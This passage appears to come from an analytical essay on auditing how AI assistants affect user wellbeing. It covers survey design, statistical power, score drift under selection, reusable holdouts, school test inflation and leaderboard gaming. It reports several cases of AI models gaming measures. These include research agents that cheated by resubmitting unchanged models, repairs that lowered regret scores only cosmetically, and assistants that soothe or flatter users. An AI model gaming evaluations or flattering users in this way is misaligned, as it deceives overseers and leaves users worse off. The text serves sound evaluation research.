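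The main reason is that the study had no comparison group. Everyone in it used Claude, and no random group of users kept the more flattering version over the summer. Without the change, life satisfaction might have fallen slightly because of the economy or the season, or it might have risen. Even the drop in flattery may not be entirely due to the model, since people may have talked to Claude about different things in September than in the spring.

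The fall in confidence illustrates the same problem. Among participants aged 18 to 24, confidence fell by 0.27 points, three times the overall figure. Anthropic found no sign that changes in Claude use explained the fall, though a headline writer could easily have blamed Claude. People who had increased their use became, if anything, slightly more confident. HuffPost Greece points out that many young people start a course or a job in September, which might make anyone feel less capable for a while. A comparison group of similar people without Claude would have shown whether the fall was seasonal.

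The second survey also reached only 28 percent of the original participants. Diario TI's *Anthropic* reports that people who had cut down their use of Claude were more likely to drop out. If some of them had cut down because Claude wasn't helping them, the September average is too favourable.

Diario TI adds that Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Researchers validate a scale partly by checking that its scores move when people's lives are known to have changed, such as after a job loss. Without that check, a flat score could mean either that nothing changed or that the question failed to detect the change. Using its own questions also makes comparisons with other surveys rough, as Anthropic acknowledges for the 70 percent figure.

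Finally, the study could easily have missed a change that mattered. The same 624 people answered in March and September, so the relevant spread is the standard deviation of each person's change between the two answers. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 2.80/√624, or about 0.11 of these standard deviations. This is fairly precise for an average over all users, but only a minority of conversations had been flattering. Suppose flattery had affected a quarter of participants, and its disappearance improved their life satisfaction by 0.3 of these standard deviations. The average improvement would be 0.075, and the study would have missed it slightly more often than not.

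Randomly assigning participants to two versions would have solved the attribution problem but made the study less sensitive. With 312 people on each version, the smallest difference it could have reliably detected was 0.22 standard deviations of life satisfaction, or about 0.16 after adjusting for the March answers, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between those and the later answers. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with the same adjustment, Anthropic would have needed about 1,600 people in the September survey, more than twice as many as it had.

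The comparison also raises an ethical problem, because it would deliberately leave some people with a version that the company believes is worse. A staggered release mostly avoids this. The company gives the new version to a random half of users a month before the rest and surveys both halves just before the second half switches. Everyone eventually gets the improvement, and the company loses only the ability to measure effects that take longer than a month to appear.

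Anthropic is planning a study of young people who do and don't use Claude. The non-users will provide a comparison group, which should help account for seasonal changes such as the start of term. But unless Anthropic assigns people at random, the two groups will also differ in whatever led some of them to use Claude and others not to. Diario TI reports that Anthropic is also testing a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want to interact with it, to see whether this makes their use more deliberate. This feature would be easier to randomise. If a random half of users received it, Anthropic could find out whether deliberate use improves wellbeing or whether people whose lives are going well use AI more deliberately.

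### Harms that wellbeing measures miss

Even a large randomised audit will miss harm that is severe but rare. Suppose a new version leaves one user in 1,300 worse off by three standard deviations, enough to put an ordinary person in crisis. Average wellbeing would fall by 0.0023 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 2.9 million answers per version. Counting crises directly works better, but it still can't rule out rare harm. If none of 6,280 respondents reports a crisis, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,100.

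A search through conversations covers far more cases than the survey. At the rates in the disempowerment study, 1.5 million conversations contain over 1,100 with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, which is enough to compare versions of a model. According to The Decoder, the same rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day on ChatGPT. An auditor therefore needs this kind of search as well as the survey, although it finds alarming conversations and not the harm that may follow from them. The worst cases often can't be traced to one alarming reply, either. Anderson and colleagues describe families who watched users grow more reliant, lose sleep and withdraw from other people over weeks. Some of those users ended up in hospital or in jail.

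A held-out measure can also miss harm to other people, because only users are surveyed. A user whom the assistant encouraged to cut off his sister may report no regret and high life satisfaction, even though his sister is miserable. Cheng and colleagues found a drop in prosocial intentions, which suggests that this may happen. Auditors could ask users what they did and how others reacted, but they would hear only the user's side. They would learn more by writing to the sister, but that would seriously invade the user's privacy.

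Some effects spread through a whole society, such as the polarisation and loss of shared facts that Anderson and colleagues mention. A comparison of versions can't measure these even in principle. If one version makes half of the users in a town more hostile in political arguments, the other half have to live with that hostility, so the difference between the two groups understates the damage.

Averages can also hide a harm that falls on one group. The gap between women and men in the spring figures for flattery is a reason to report their results separately. But detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between a version's effects on women and men takes about 6,280 people per version, four times the 1,570 needed to detect an overall effect of that size.

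Slow changes are the hardest to detect with a survey after four weeks. If an assistant lowered its users' self-reliance by 0.01 standard deviations a month, detecting this after one month would take about 157,000 answers per version. After two years the difference would be 0.24 standard deviations, and about 270 answers per version would be enough, but by then the developer would have replaced both versions several times. A company could instead withhold one lasting feature, such as memory of past conversations, from a small random group of users for a year or two. Benefits can also fade. Anderson and colleagues point out that people get used to improvements in their lives, so a gain at four weeks may be gone by the end of the year.

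People's standards may shift as well. In Anthropic's interviews, a quarter of participants aged 18 to 24 said one of their skills had got worse since they started using AI, compared with 7 percent of those aged 45 and over. Yet HuffPost Greece reports that people who had lost a skill did not rate their capabilities any lower. The researchers suspect that many now count what they can do with AI's help as part of their own abilities. That may be reasonable, as it is for someone who can no longer do long division but owns a calculator, but it means that asking people how capable they feel can't detect the loss of a skill. To detect that loss, an auditor would have to ask people to do something without the assistant, such as write a difficult letter, and compare the results with those of people who had used a different version or none.

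## How long the measure stays informative once teams watch it

A developer who keeps the regret survey out of training will still want to check the results before every major release. Because each result can influence what the team builds next, the score can become less reliable in two ways. The team may fit its choices to chance features of one sample, such as a month in which the respondents happened to have few troubles. Surveying new people or writing new test items fixes this overfitting. The score may also drift away from what the survey is meant to measure, because successive versions of the AI get better at raising it without helping anyone. New respondents don't fix drift, since they will give the same misleading answers as the old ones.

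### Luck and drift in numbers

Suppose a team surveys users of 20 versions that are all equally good for them. With about 1,100 answers per version, each version's average has a standard error of 0.03 standard deviations. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring version will look 1.87 × 0.03 = 0.056 standard deviations better than average. This lead is due entirely to chance, so if the team surveys another 1,100 users of that version, the expected lead is zero.

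Now suppose the surveys are so large that luck hardly matters, but the versions do differ. Their true benefit varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. Effects that change only the score, such as a soothing tone that lowers reported regret, vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.04. The score then has a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and the highest-scoring of the 20 leads by 0.093. Only 9/25 of that lead, or 0.034, is benefit, by the same arithmetic as in regressional Goodhart. A survey of new users will still show a lead of 0.093, because the soothing tone works on them too.

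The last row of the table combines the two cases, with 1,100 answers for each of 20 versions that differ as described.

| | Lead in the first survey | Lead in a fresh survey | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal versions, sampling luck | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| Different versions, no sampling luck | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.034 |
| Different versions, sampling luck | 0.109 | 0.080 | 0.029 |

In the combined case, the lead shrinks by about a quarter, to 0.080, when the team repeats the survey. Repeating the survey removes the luck, but almost two-thirds of the remaining lead does nothing for users, even though the team might reasonably conclude that all of it is real.

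Drift also accumulates over releases. If a team chooses the better of two such versions ten times in a row, and each gain carries over to the next release, the score rises by about 0.28 but the benefit rises by only about 0.10. The company could truthfully say that it surveyed new users every time and still report almost three times the real improvement.

Users do gain in this example, and the tenth choice is as well informed as the first if the two standard deviations stay the same. But the standard deviation of benefit may shrink, because a team is likely to find the obvious improvements early, such as no longer telling people that a bad plan is brilliant. The remaining versions may then differ little in benefit while still differing in tone. If the standard deviation of benefit falls to 0.01 and that of the score-only effects stays at 0.04, the highest-scoring of 20 versions leads by 0.077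 on the score but by less than 0.005 in benefit. By then the survey barely helps the team choose, even though nobody has changed a question or leaked an answer.

### How many answers a fixed test can give

A survey can go to new people each time, but a set of test conversations is usually fixed, because writing good ones is slow and expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, includes a way to calculate how much a team could overfit to such a set. The calculation needs only a count of the answers the team could have received.

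Suppose the test consists of n conversations drawn at random from the situations the developer cares about, each marked between 0 and 1. If a team picks a model without reference to the test, its average mark will usually be close to the average it would get across all such situations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the chance of a discrepancy larger than ε is at most

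2e^(−2nε²).

Now suppose the team has already put k earlier models through the test, learned only whether each passed, and let the answers guide what it built next. There are 2^k possible sequences of answers, so the team could have ended up with at most 2^k different models. Anyone who knew the team's plans could have listed them all before the test began. The inequality therefore applies to each model on the list, and the chance that it fails for at least one of them is at most 2^k times as large. Setting 2^k × 2e^(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

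ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

The final model's score is within ε of its true average with probability at least 1 − δ, however the team used the answers. The limits for δ = 0.05 are below.

| Test conversations | No earlier answers | 5 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.189 | 0.296 | 0.604 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.191 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.060 |

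With 10,000 conversations, 20 answers from the test roughly double the possible error, from 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. With 100 conversations, the minimum that Anthropic suggests for complex conversations, the possible error is almost 14 points even before anyone reuses the test. These are worst cases, and ordinary teams will introduce much less error. If 20 models all have a true pass rate of 70 percent on a set of 10,000, the highest score among them will be only about 0.9 points too high by chance.

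The formula also shows why telling a team only whether it passed is worth the inconvenience. If each of the 10,000 conversations is marked right or wrong, an exact score carries up to 13.3 bits, so 20 exact scores can carry as much information as 266 pass-or-fail answers. That raises the limit from 3.0 points to 9.7. The limit is lowest for a team that submits models until one passes and then stops. The team learns only how many attempts failed, so with up to 20 attempts it can end up with only 20 different models, and the limit is 1.8 points.

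### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, a procedure that lets a team check far more results against the same data. The team works freely on one dataset and can check its results on a second, sealed dataset only through a program. If the results on the two datasets are close, the program confirms only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the sealed result with random noise added, so the team learns that it has overfitted but not exactly what the sealed data look like.

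A developer could split 10,000 test conversations into an open half and a sealed half. Suppose the assistant passes 81 percent of the open half and 80 percent of the sealed half, and the threshold for reporting a gap is 3 points. The program reports that the halves agree. The team then rewrites the system prompt until the assistant passes 87 percent of the open half, but it still passes only 80 percent of the sealed half. The program now reports a gap, so the team knows that the new prompt fits the open conversations too closely.

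The number of checks that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set, but its guarantee lasts only while the number of times the team has overfitted stays below a limit that grows with the square of the set's size. A companion method, SparseValidate, accepts any yes-or-no question and relies on most answers being unsurprising. If at most two of 20 checks have bad results, only 211 sequences of answers are possible instead of about a million. This lowers the limit that the formula above gives for 10,000 conversations from 3.0 to 2.1 points.

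Both methods protect only against overfitting. Thresholdout's guarantee assumes that the open and sealed conversations are independent draws from the same source, and a grader that gives higher scores to a soothing tone will do so equally in both halves. A version that has learned the tone would therefore gain as much on the sealed half as on the open one, and the program would detect no problem.

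### Benchmarks that researchers reused for years

Image recognition researchers tuned their models against the same public test sets for years, but this did less damage than many had feared. To test the effect, Recht and colleagues built new versions of two collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They began with the smaller collection in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that tuning models on the test error had not led to overfitting. The best models' advantage over older ones was even larger on the new photographs.

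*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the work to a much larger collection and found that models ranked almost the same on the new test sets as on the old. Each percentage point gained on the original set corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been exploiting quirks of the original test photographs, the later models' lead should have shrunk on the new sets.

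The models still had trouble with the new photographs, which the 2018 paper attributes to natural variation in the images. A developer who replaces its test conversations should expect a similar drop. If a model's pass rate falls from 85 percent on the old set to 78 percent on the new one, the model may have overfitted to the old conversations, or the new ones may be a little harder. Testing an old model that nobody tuned on either set helps distinguish these explanations. If its pass rate also drops by seven points, the new conversations are probably just harder, and a pass mark based on the old ones would reject models unfairly.

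Those results are encouraging about overfitting, but they provide little evidence about drift. The photographs already had the right labels, so a model could hardly do better on new ones without recognising more of what was in them. But an assistant can get better ratings in many ways without being more useful.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, is closer to a wellbeing survey in this respect. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. New people ask new questions every day, so developers have no fixed set of items to memorise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data covering 2 million votes and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025, and nevertheless found two ways developers could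 raise their scores.

Some companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 20 points better than it was. That gap would come from luck in selection, so new votes on the chosen version would remove it if the site discarded the old votes.

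New votes would not remove the other advantage, access to the visitors' prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 29.7 percent combined. To test how much such data helped, they trained a model on mixtures containing increasing shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

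Part of that gain could be real improvement at what visitors want, but a win rate on Arena-style prompts can't show how much. Singh and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as overfitting to the Arena rather than progress in general quality. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site showed visitors one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. The training experiment depends less on their view of the site's policies. Its result should worry an auditor most, because a steady supply of new respondents didn't prevent a model from more than doubling its win rate by learning what such respondents like.

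### A school district that changed its test

Schools faced this problem before AI developers did. Many American states and districts judge schools by pupils' scores on one test, and researchers check the gains against another test that has few or no consequences. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this in a large, poor, unnamed urban district where schools felt pressure to do well on a commercial multiple-choice test. The district used one such test until spring 1986 and a different one from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

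The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for third-graders tested in spring and 0.1 is about a month of schooling.

| Year | Mathematics test | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

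The district's official results fell in 1987 and then recovered, but the recovery did not extend to the old test. Pupils who took it in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. After the researchers adjusted for the old test's outdated norms, its 1990 score was 3.7, six months below the new test's. The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, and one scored more than three years lower.

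The comparison doesn't show that children were learning less mathematics. Teachers had probably prepared their classes for the old test while it counted, so the 1986 score may have been inflated too, and the four-month fall may only be that inflation disappearing. The new test's more recent and harder norms also caused part of the 1987 drop. Most likely, the children's mathematics changed little while each test's score rose as schools got used to it. If so, most of the six-month gain between 1987 and 1990 was specific to the test, and much of it came within a year of the changeover.

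Koretz and colleagues ran two further comparisons that separate overfitting from drift unusually well. They gave one group of pupils a parallel form of the current test, with different questions built to the same design. In mathematics, the pupils' median was 4.9 on the official test and 4.8 on the parallel form, and reading and vocabulary scores were equally close. Teachers had therefore not simply drilled the questions on the official form. The result also makes it unlikely that pupils stopped trying when a test didn't count.

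Another group took a test that covered the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions. The researchers expected this test to be harder, so they used pupils in two other districts to put it on the same scale as the official one. Even after this adjustment, pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading. An auditor who had relied on the parallel form would have concluded that the official scores were sound. A parallel form of a wellbeing survey would be the same questionnaire with reworded questions, and it could miss drift in the same way.

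The evidence from this district covers only one grade, the researchers called their findings preliminary, and the pattern was weaker in reading. Reading scores on the old test also fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, but the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990 because its official score had hardly recovered after the changeover. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, calls the evidence for inflated scores "less than abundant" and objects that the district and its tests are not identified. The second objection is fair because nobody else can check the result, although the district took part only on condition of anonymity. Another district pulled out weeks before testing because it feared being recognised.

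### Kentucky's gains

Kentucky is easier to check, because the state and both tests are public. In the 1990s it rewarded or penalised schools largely according to changes in their scores on a state assessment called KIRIS. KIRIS had pupils carry out tasks as well as answer questions, which reformers hoped would make narrow coaching less useful. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998) examined how much of the improvement was real, partly by comparing KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carries no rewards or penalties for individual schools.

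Education Week (2008) reports that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the national assessment. Daniel Koretz, who led the study of the unnamed district, told the magazine that the state gains were "bogus". According to the report's abstract, as reproduced by the bookseller nejlevnejsi-knihy.cz, the state's mathematics gains over the same two years were about a quarter as large on the national assessment as on the state test. High-school science gains were about a fifth as large on a college-admissions test as on the state test.

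Even the quarter of the gain that also appeared on the national assessment may overstate what the policy achieved, because other states made similar gains on that assessment. The state and national results diverged this far in only two years, even though the state had designed its test partly around the national assessment's framework.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* raises an objection about a similar dispute in Texas. If a state test follows the state's curriculum and the national test is more general, state scores should rise faster even when teachers do nothing but teach the curriculum well. In AI, scores on a rubric about frank relationship advice should likewise improve more than scores on a survey about regret over decisions of every kind. So a gap between two measures is evidence of inflation only when it is larger than their difference in coverage would explain. Coverage is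 a weaker explanation in Kentucky than in Texas because of the shared framework, though it could account for some of the gap.

In the Kentucky data, schools with large gains also tended to do unusually well on questions reused from earlier years compared with new ones, which suggests that teachers had coached pupils on old papers. The abstract describes this internal evidence as more ambiguous than the comparisons with other tests. Still, it suggests an easy precaution, which is to build audit questions into the ordinary test so that it can reveal score inflation in individual schools. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* describes a project on such "self-monitoring assessments".

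A developer could do the same by adding 200 new conversations to a test of 1,000 old ones. If the pass rate rises from 75 to 85 percent on the old conversations but is only 77 percent on equally difficult new ones, most of the gain is overfitting. Some of the new conversations should also differ in format because, as the parallel form showed, the check will otherwise miss drift.

*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a review of American school accountability, discusses a more radical remedy. The tests used to judge teachers and schools could change substantially every year, with no fixed formats or balance of topics, leaving teachers little to coach for except the curriculum. This is possible because the statistical models that compare schools use pupils' earlier scores only to predict their current ones, so the two tests don't need to be on the same scale.

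An audit that randomly assigns users to the old or the new version can also change its questions from year to year, as long as both groups answer the same ones. The developer would lose the long-term trend unless it kept a few questions constant. Changing the questions also makes it harder for an assistant to coach its users on the answers.

### Budgeting looks and replacing measures

None of these cases shows how quickly a wellbeing measure for an AI assistant decays. The closest timescales are Kentucky's two years and the district's three, and both concern teachers adapting to an exam. An AI developer may choose among dozens of versions in a month, so its measure could decay sooner. But a team that receives one pass-or-fail answer per release has far less information to adapt to than a teacher with last year's exam paper. Any schedule is therefore partly a guess, so a developer should watch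 for decay as well as plan for it.

For a fixed set of test conversations, the formula gives a budget. The developer decides how large an error it can tolerate and solves for k:

k = (2nε² − ln(2/δ)) / ln 2.

With 2,000 conversations, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, the budget is nine pass-or-fail answers, so the tenth model's mark is still within the tolerance but the eleventh's might not be. At four releases a year, ten models take two and a half years, after which the team needs new conversations. With 1,000 conversations the budget is a single answer, which is a good reason to write more conversations or accept a larger error. The budget is deliberately cautious, so a team that exceeds it by two or three answers can keep using the test but can no longer claim the guarantee.

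Only distinct results use up the budget, so a hundred employees who see the same answer use no more of it than one does. A dashboard that updates every week uses a lot of the budget, because 52 pass-or-fail answers a year raise the limit for 10,000 conversations from 1.4 to 4.5 points, and 52 exact scores raise it to about 16. Teams that want weekly numbers should get them from a working measure.

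A survey with new respondents each time needs a different rule, because overfitting is a problem only when the team picks the best of several versions and reports the score that version was picked for. The team can avoid this by surveying a fresh group about the chosen version before reporting a score. Drift limits how long the survey stays informative, and detecting it takes a second measure that works differently, such as asking people what they did instead of how they feel.

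Suppose that when the developer starts using the regret survey, a version that improves the regret score by 0.10 standard deviations also improves the record of what people did by 0.06, on average. Two years later, the developer randomly assigns some users to the two-year-old version for a few weeks and the rest to the current one. The current version's regret score is better by 0.20, so if the survey is still as informative as it was, the record of actions should be better by about 0.12. If the record is better by only 0.03, the same gain on the survey now comes with a quarter of the improvement in actions that it used to. Telling 0.03 from 0.12 takes about 1,900 answers per version. Comparing consecutive releases would take far more, because the gap between the expected and actual improvement grows only a little with each release. Some people in the test get advice from an outdated assistant,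 so the developer should leave out old versions with known dangers.

The developer should set the threshold for retiring the survey before looking at the comparison, for example when the expected improvement in the second measure has fallen by half. It should also run the replacement alongside the old survey for at least two releases. The district switched tests between one spring and the next, and its mathematics scores fell by half a school year for reasons that researchers took years to work out. The replacement should use a different method from the old survey, because a reworded version would keep the old one's drift. Teams can then use the old survey as a working measure.

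## Acting on a bad result without training on it

A developer who does nothing when the four-week survey shows that regret has risen from 10 to 14 percent has wasted the survey. But if engineers keep adjusting the assistant until regret is back at 10 percent, the survey has shaped the model much as a training signal would, only more slowly. The developer can avoid both problems by responding in ways that pass little of the survey's information to the people building the model.

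### Responses in order of how much they leak

The developer can withhold the new version or roll it back, as OpenAI did with a flattering update in 2025. This uses only the audit's pass or fail result, so the next version's result will be almost as informative as it would have been otherwise, provided the developer counts the failures. It is also the fastest way to stop the harm. But it doesn't explain what went wrong, and another version trained the same way will probably fail too.

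To find the cause, the team can interview users who were not in the survey and, with their consent, read their conversations. It might learn that people kept coming back about the same partner and got the same reassurance each time. A fix based on this should help users whether or not it changes the survey results, so a later fall in regret is still good evidence that the fix worked. Reading the conversations of respondents who reported regret would be quicker, but the team would also learn what makes people report regret, such as a blunt final message, and could remove that without helping anyone.

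If the investigation points to a faulty training signal, the developer can correct it, for example by giving thumbs-ups less weight in the reward. If thumbs-ups were the cause, regret should fall in the next survey. A fall after the first correction is convincing evidence, but a fall becomes less convincing with each further correction the developer has to try.

Tuning until the measure recovers is closer to training on it, because the team tries many changes and keeps whichever ones lower the regret users report. Later survey results mostly show that the tuning changed the measure. Some of the improvement may be real, as it was when a team picked the best of 20 versions by score, but the survey can't show how much.

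Adding the measure to the reward leaks the most information about it into training. A low regret figure is then almost no evidence by itself that the assistant has improved, so the developer needs another measure to find out.

### Repairs tested on held-out benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether repairs to AI models carry over to measures that didn't guide the repairs. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to fix ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy and deception, one fault at a time. For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks, and the researchers held out another benchmark that the agents never saw. According to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a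 perfect score on the benchmarks they could see.

On the held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the original model for all ten faults. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to study further. From then on, they treated the benchmarks as validation sets and used Petri, a tool in which a language model invents test conversations, as the final test. The chosen methods also beat the original models on Petri for almost every fault.

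The study also produced a clear example of a cosmetic repair. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing, and received scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had no scores from, the method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other. A developer who repairs an assistant against a single survey could likewise improve the survey result without fixing the underlying problem.

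Pushing the visible scores higher also brought diminishing returns. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is better, the model scored 7.5 originally, 5.4 with a mid-ranked method and 5.7 with the top-ranked one. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of two faults, and are careful not to conclude that the gains level off.

Some repairs worked by making the model less useful. In a run that targeted ten harms together, including emotional reliance, the highest-scoring version closed 64.5 percent of the gap on sycophancy and delusion, but the researchers rejected it because it refused more harmless requests. The best acceptable version closed 16.7 percent. An assistant could likewise reduce regret by declining to discuss relationships, so a developer should check, with a sufficiently sensitive test, that a repaired version is still helpful. In the main experiment,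 instruction-following scores fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but all ten passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents' behavior also shows why failed attempts need counting. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. This was the only kind of cheating that reached a top-three place.

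These results are encouraging, but they come from benchmarks for familiar faults, and no users took part. The held-out benchmarks were chosen to test the same mechanism as the visible ones, and a few were other parts of the same benchmark. Nobody tested whether the repairs persist after extensive further training. In a separate experiment, an agent brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 percent on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72 percent. But the agent had been optimising that audit score, so this was not a held-out test.

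### A procedure for repairs

A developer can get most of the benefit of an audit while leaking little by following five steps.

1. Before anyone sees a result, write down the pass mark and what will happen to a version that misses it. Otherwise people will be tempted to explain a bad result away.
2. Have an analyst outside the team tell the builders only whether the version passed.
3. Let the builders look for the cause using working measures, and interviews and conversations from people outside the survey. They should record the suspected cause and the planned repair before testing it.
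4. Test the repaired version on the original held-out measure and, if it passes, on a second one that uses a different method.
5. Retire a held-out measure once anyone has used its details to design a repair, or once it has failed a fixed number of repaired versions. It can then become a working measure.

The second measure matters because a cosmetic repair may well pass the regret survey. Suppose 30 percent of repairs are genuine, and that 90 percent of genuine repairs and 50 percent of cosmetic ones pass the survey. Passing it raises the chance that a repair is genuine only from 30 to 44 percent. If the second measure passes 90 percent of genuine repairs and 10 percent of cosmetic ones, and its errors are independent of the survey's, passing both raises the chance to 87 percent.

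The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends similar precautions for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) encourages companies to use new test cases after retraining an algorithm. A company that wants to reuse old cases should set a small limit on how often it uses each one, and give the algorithm's developers only summary results. It should also report results on reused and new cases separately, to reveal any tuning to the old ones. These recommendations aren't binding, and they protect mainly against overfitting, not drift.

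### One fault over three releases

A hypothetical company tests each release on a random group of users before giving it to everyone. It trains on a rubric and uses test conversations as a working measure. Its held-out measures are the regret survey and phone interviews. In the interviews, a research agency asks a separate group of users whether they have dealt with the problem they discussed. Each measure gets 4,000 answers per version. A release passes if the 95 percent confidence intervals rule out both a rise of more than 2 points in regret and a rise of more than 3 points in the share of people still putting the problem off. For simplicity, the current version's figures stay the same throughout.

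| | Current version | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the original rubric (trained) | 70 | 78 | 80 | 74 |
| Test conversations passed (working) | 82% | 81% | 90% | 89% |
| Users reporting regret (held out) | 10% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Users still putting the problem off (held out) | 30% | 36% | 36% | 30% |

Release 1 fails on regret, so the company keeps using the current version. The builders learn only that the release failed. They interview other users, many of whom say the assistant kept reassuring them until it was too late to act. The builders add test conversations in which a user returns several times with the same worry. They then train the assistant to admit uncertainty and to remind people that they are doing the best they can with what they know.

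Release 2 does much better on the test conversations, and regret falls back to 10 percent. The analyst therefore opens the phone interviews and finds that 36 percent of users are still putting the problem off. The reminder lowered reported regret by making users feel better about waiting, but it didn't change what they did. This happened even though nobody had cheated or seen the survey answers.

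After hearing that release 2 has also failed, the builders interview its users and find that they feel calm but haven't acted. The builders trace this to the rubric, which rewards a comforting tone. They remove that reward, add one for replies that help the user decide on a next step, and train again. Release 3 passes both held-out measures. It scores lower than release 1 on the original rubric, as expected if some of the earlier marks were for comfort alone.

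The company can be fairly confident in this repair, because the builders had learned nothing from the held-out measures except that two releases had failed. It should still report that release 3 was the third attempt. The regret survey should now become a working measure, since a release with only a cosmetic repair passed it. One repaired version has failed the phone interviews, so under a limit of two such failures the company can keep using them, but it should start preparing a replacement.

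### When to spend a measure

Withholding users' survey answers from the model's developers can prolong harm, because the answers may contain exactly what the developers need to know. Users may also reasonably expect the company to use what they said. But the company can usually stop most of the harm by going back to the previous version of the model, which doesn't require anyone to read the answers. After that, withholding them mainly delays improvements.

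The objection is much stronger when the company has no better version to go back to. In the earlier example, a rise in regret from 10 to 14 percent meant 4,000 more people a month regretting a decision. If that version must stay in service, and reading the answers would cut the repair time from three months to one, keeping them sealed would lead to 8,000 more regretted decisions. In that case, most developers should read the answers and pay for a new survey. They should then confirm the repair on a measure whose details the builders haven't seen.

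Severe harm can justify giving up a measure's use as an audit even sooner. If several respondents write that the assistant encouraged them to stop eating, the analyst should pass this on immediately. Someone should also contact those respondents and offer help, which doesn't feed any results into training. But builders under pressure could call any bad result urgent, so the company should decide beforehand which harms qualify and have someone outside the team judge each case.

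### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because a treatment may be harming patients before a trial ends, but acting on early results can bias the trial. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee of independent experts, who review the results as they accumulate and advise the company or institution running the trial to continue, change or stop it. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, says the committee is often the only group that can see how the treatments compare while the trial is running. It recommends agreeing on a written charter before the first interim analysis, and says the committee should not help redesign the trial after seeing those comparisons.

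Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If two versions are equally good and an analyst tests the accumulating answers five times at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 14 percent. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time brings that chance back to 5 percent. The FDA guidance usually accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit. A developer can reasonably do the same, stopping a test early if regret looks clearly worse but never passing a version early.

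Stopping early could have spared many users of release 1 from regret. If one person in ten answers, getting 4,000 answers means giving the release to 40,000 people, about 1,600 of whom would regret a decision they otherwise wouldn't have regretted. If the company had checked after every 800 answers per version and used the 0.016 limit, it would probably have stopped by the second check, when 16,000 people had received the release and about 640 had been affected this way. But regret takes four weeks to measure, so this works only if the company adds users in batches and waits for answers from one batch before starting the next. The FDA describes the same difficulty in short trials that enrol patients quickly, where a committee may have little chance to intervene.

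Committees can also recommend less than stopping a trial, such as excluding patients at higher risk, lowering the dose or warning participants. Similarly, a developer could withhold a release only from people asking about relationships, or warn them about the fault. Everyone else would still benefit from the release, but more information would leak to the builders than if they learned only that the model had failed, because they would also learn where the harm is concentrated.

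The comparison with drug trials is weakest after the trial ends. A company whose drug fails may develop another and test it against the same outcome, such as deaths within a year, without making that outcome less reliable. An AI developer who does the same with a regret survey may end up with an assistant that keeps people from reporting regret they feel.

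## Why organisations end up optimising the measure anyway

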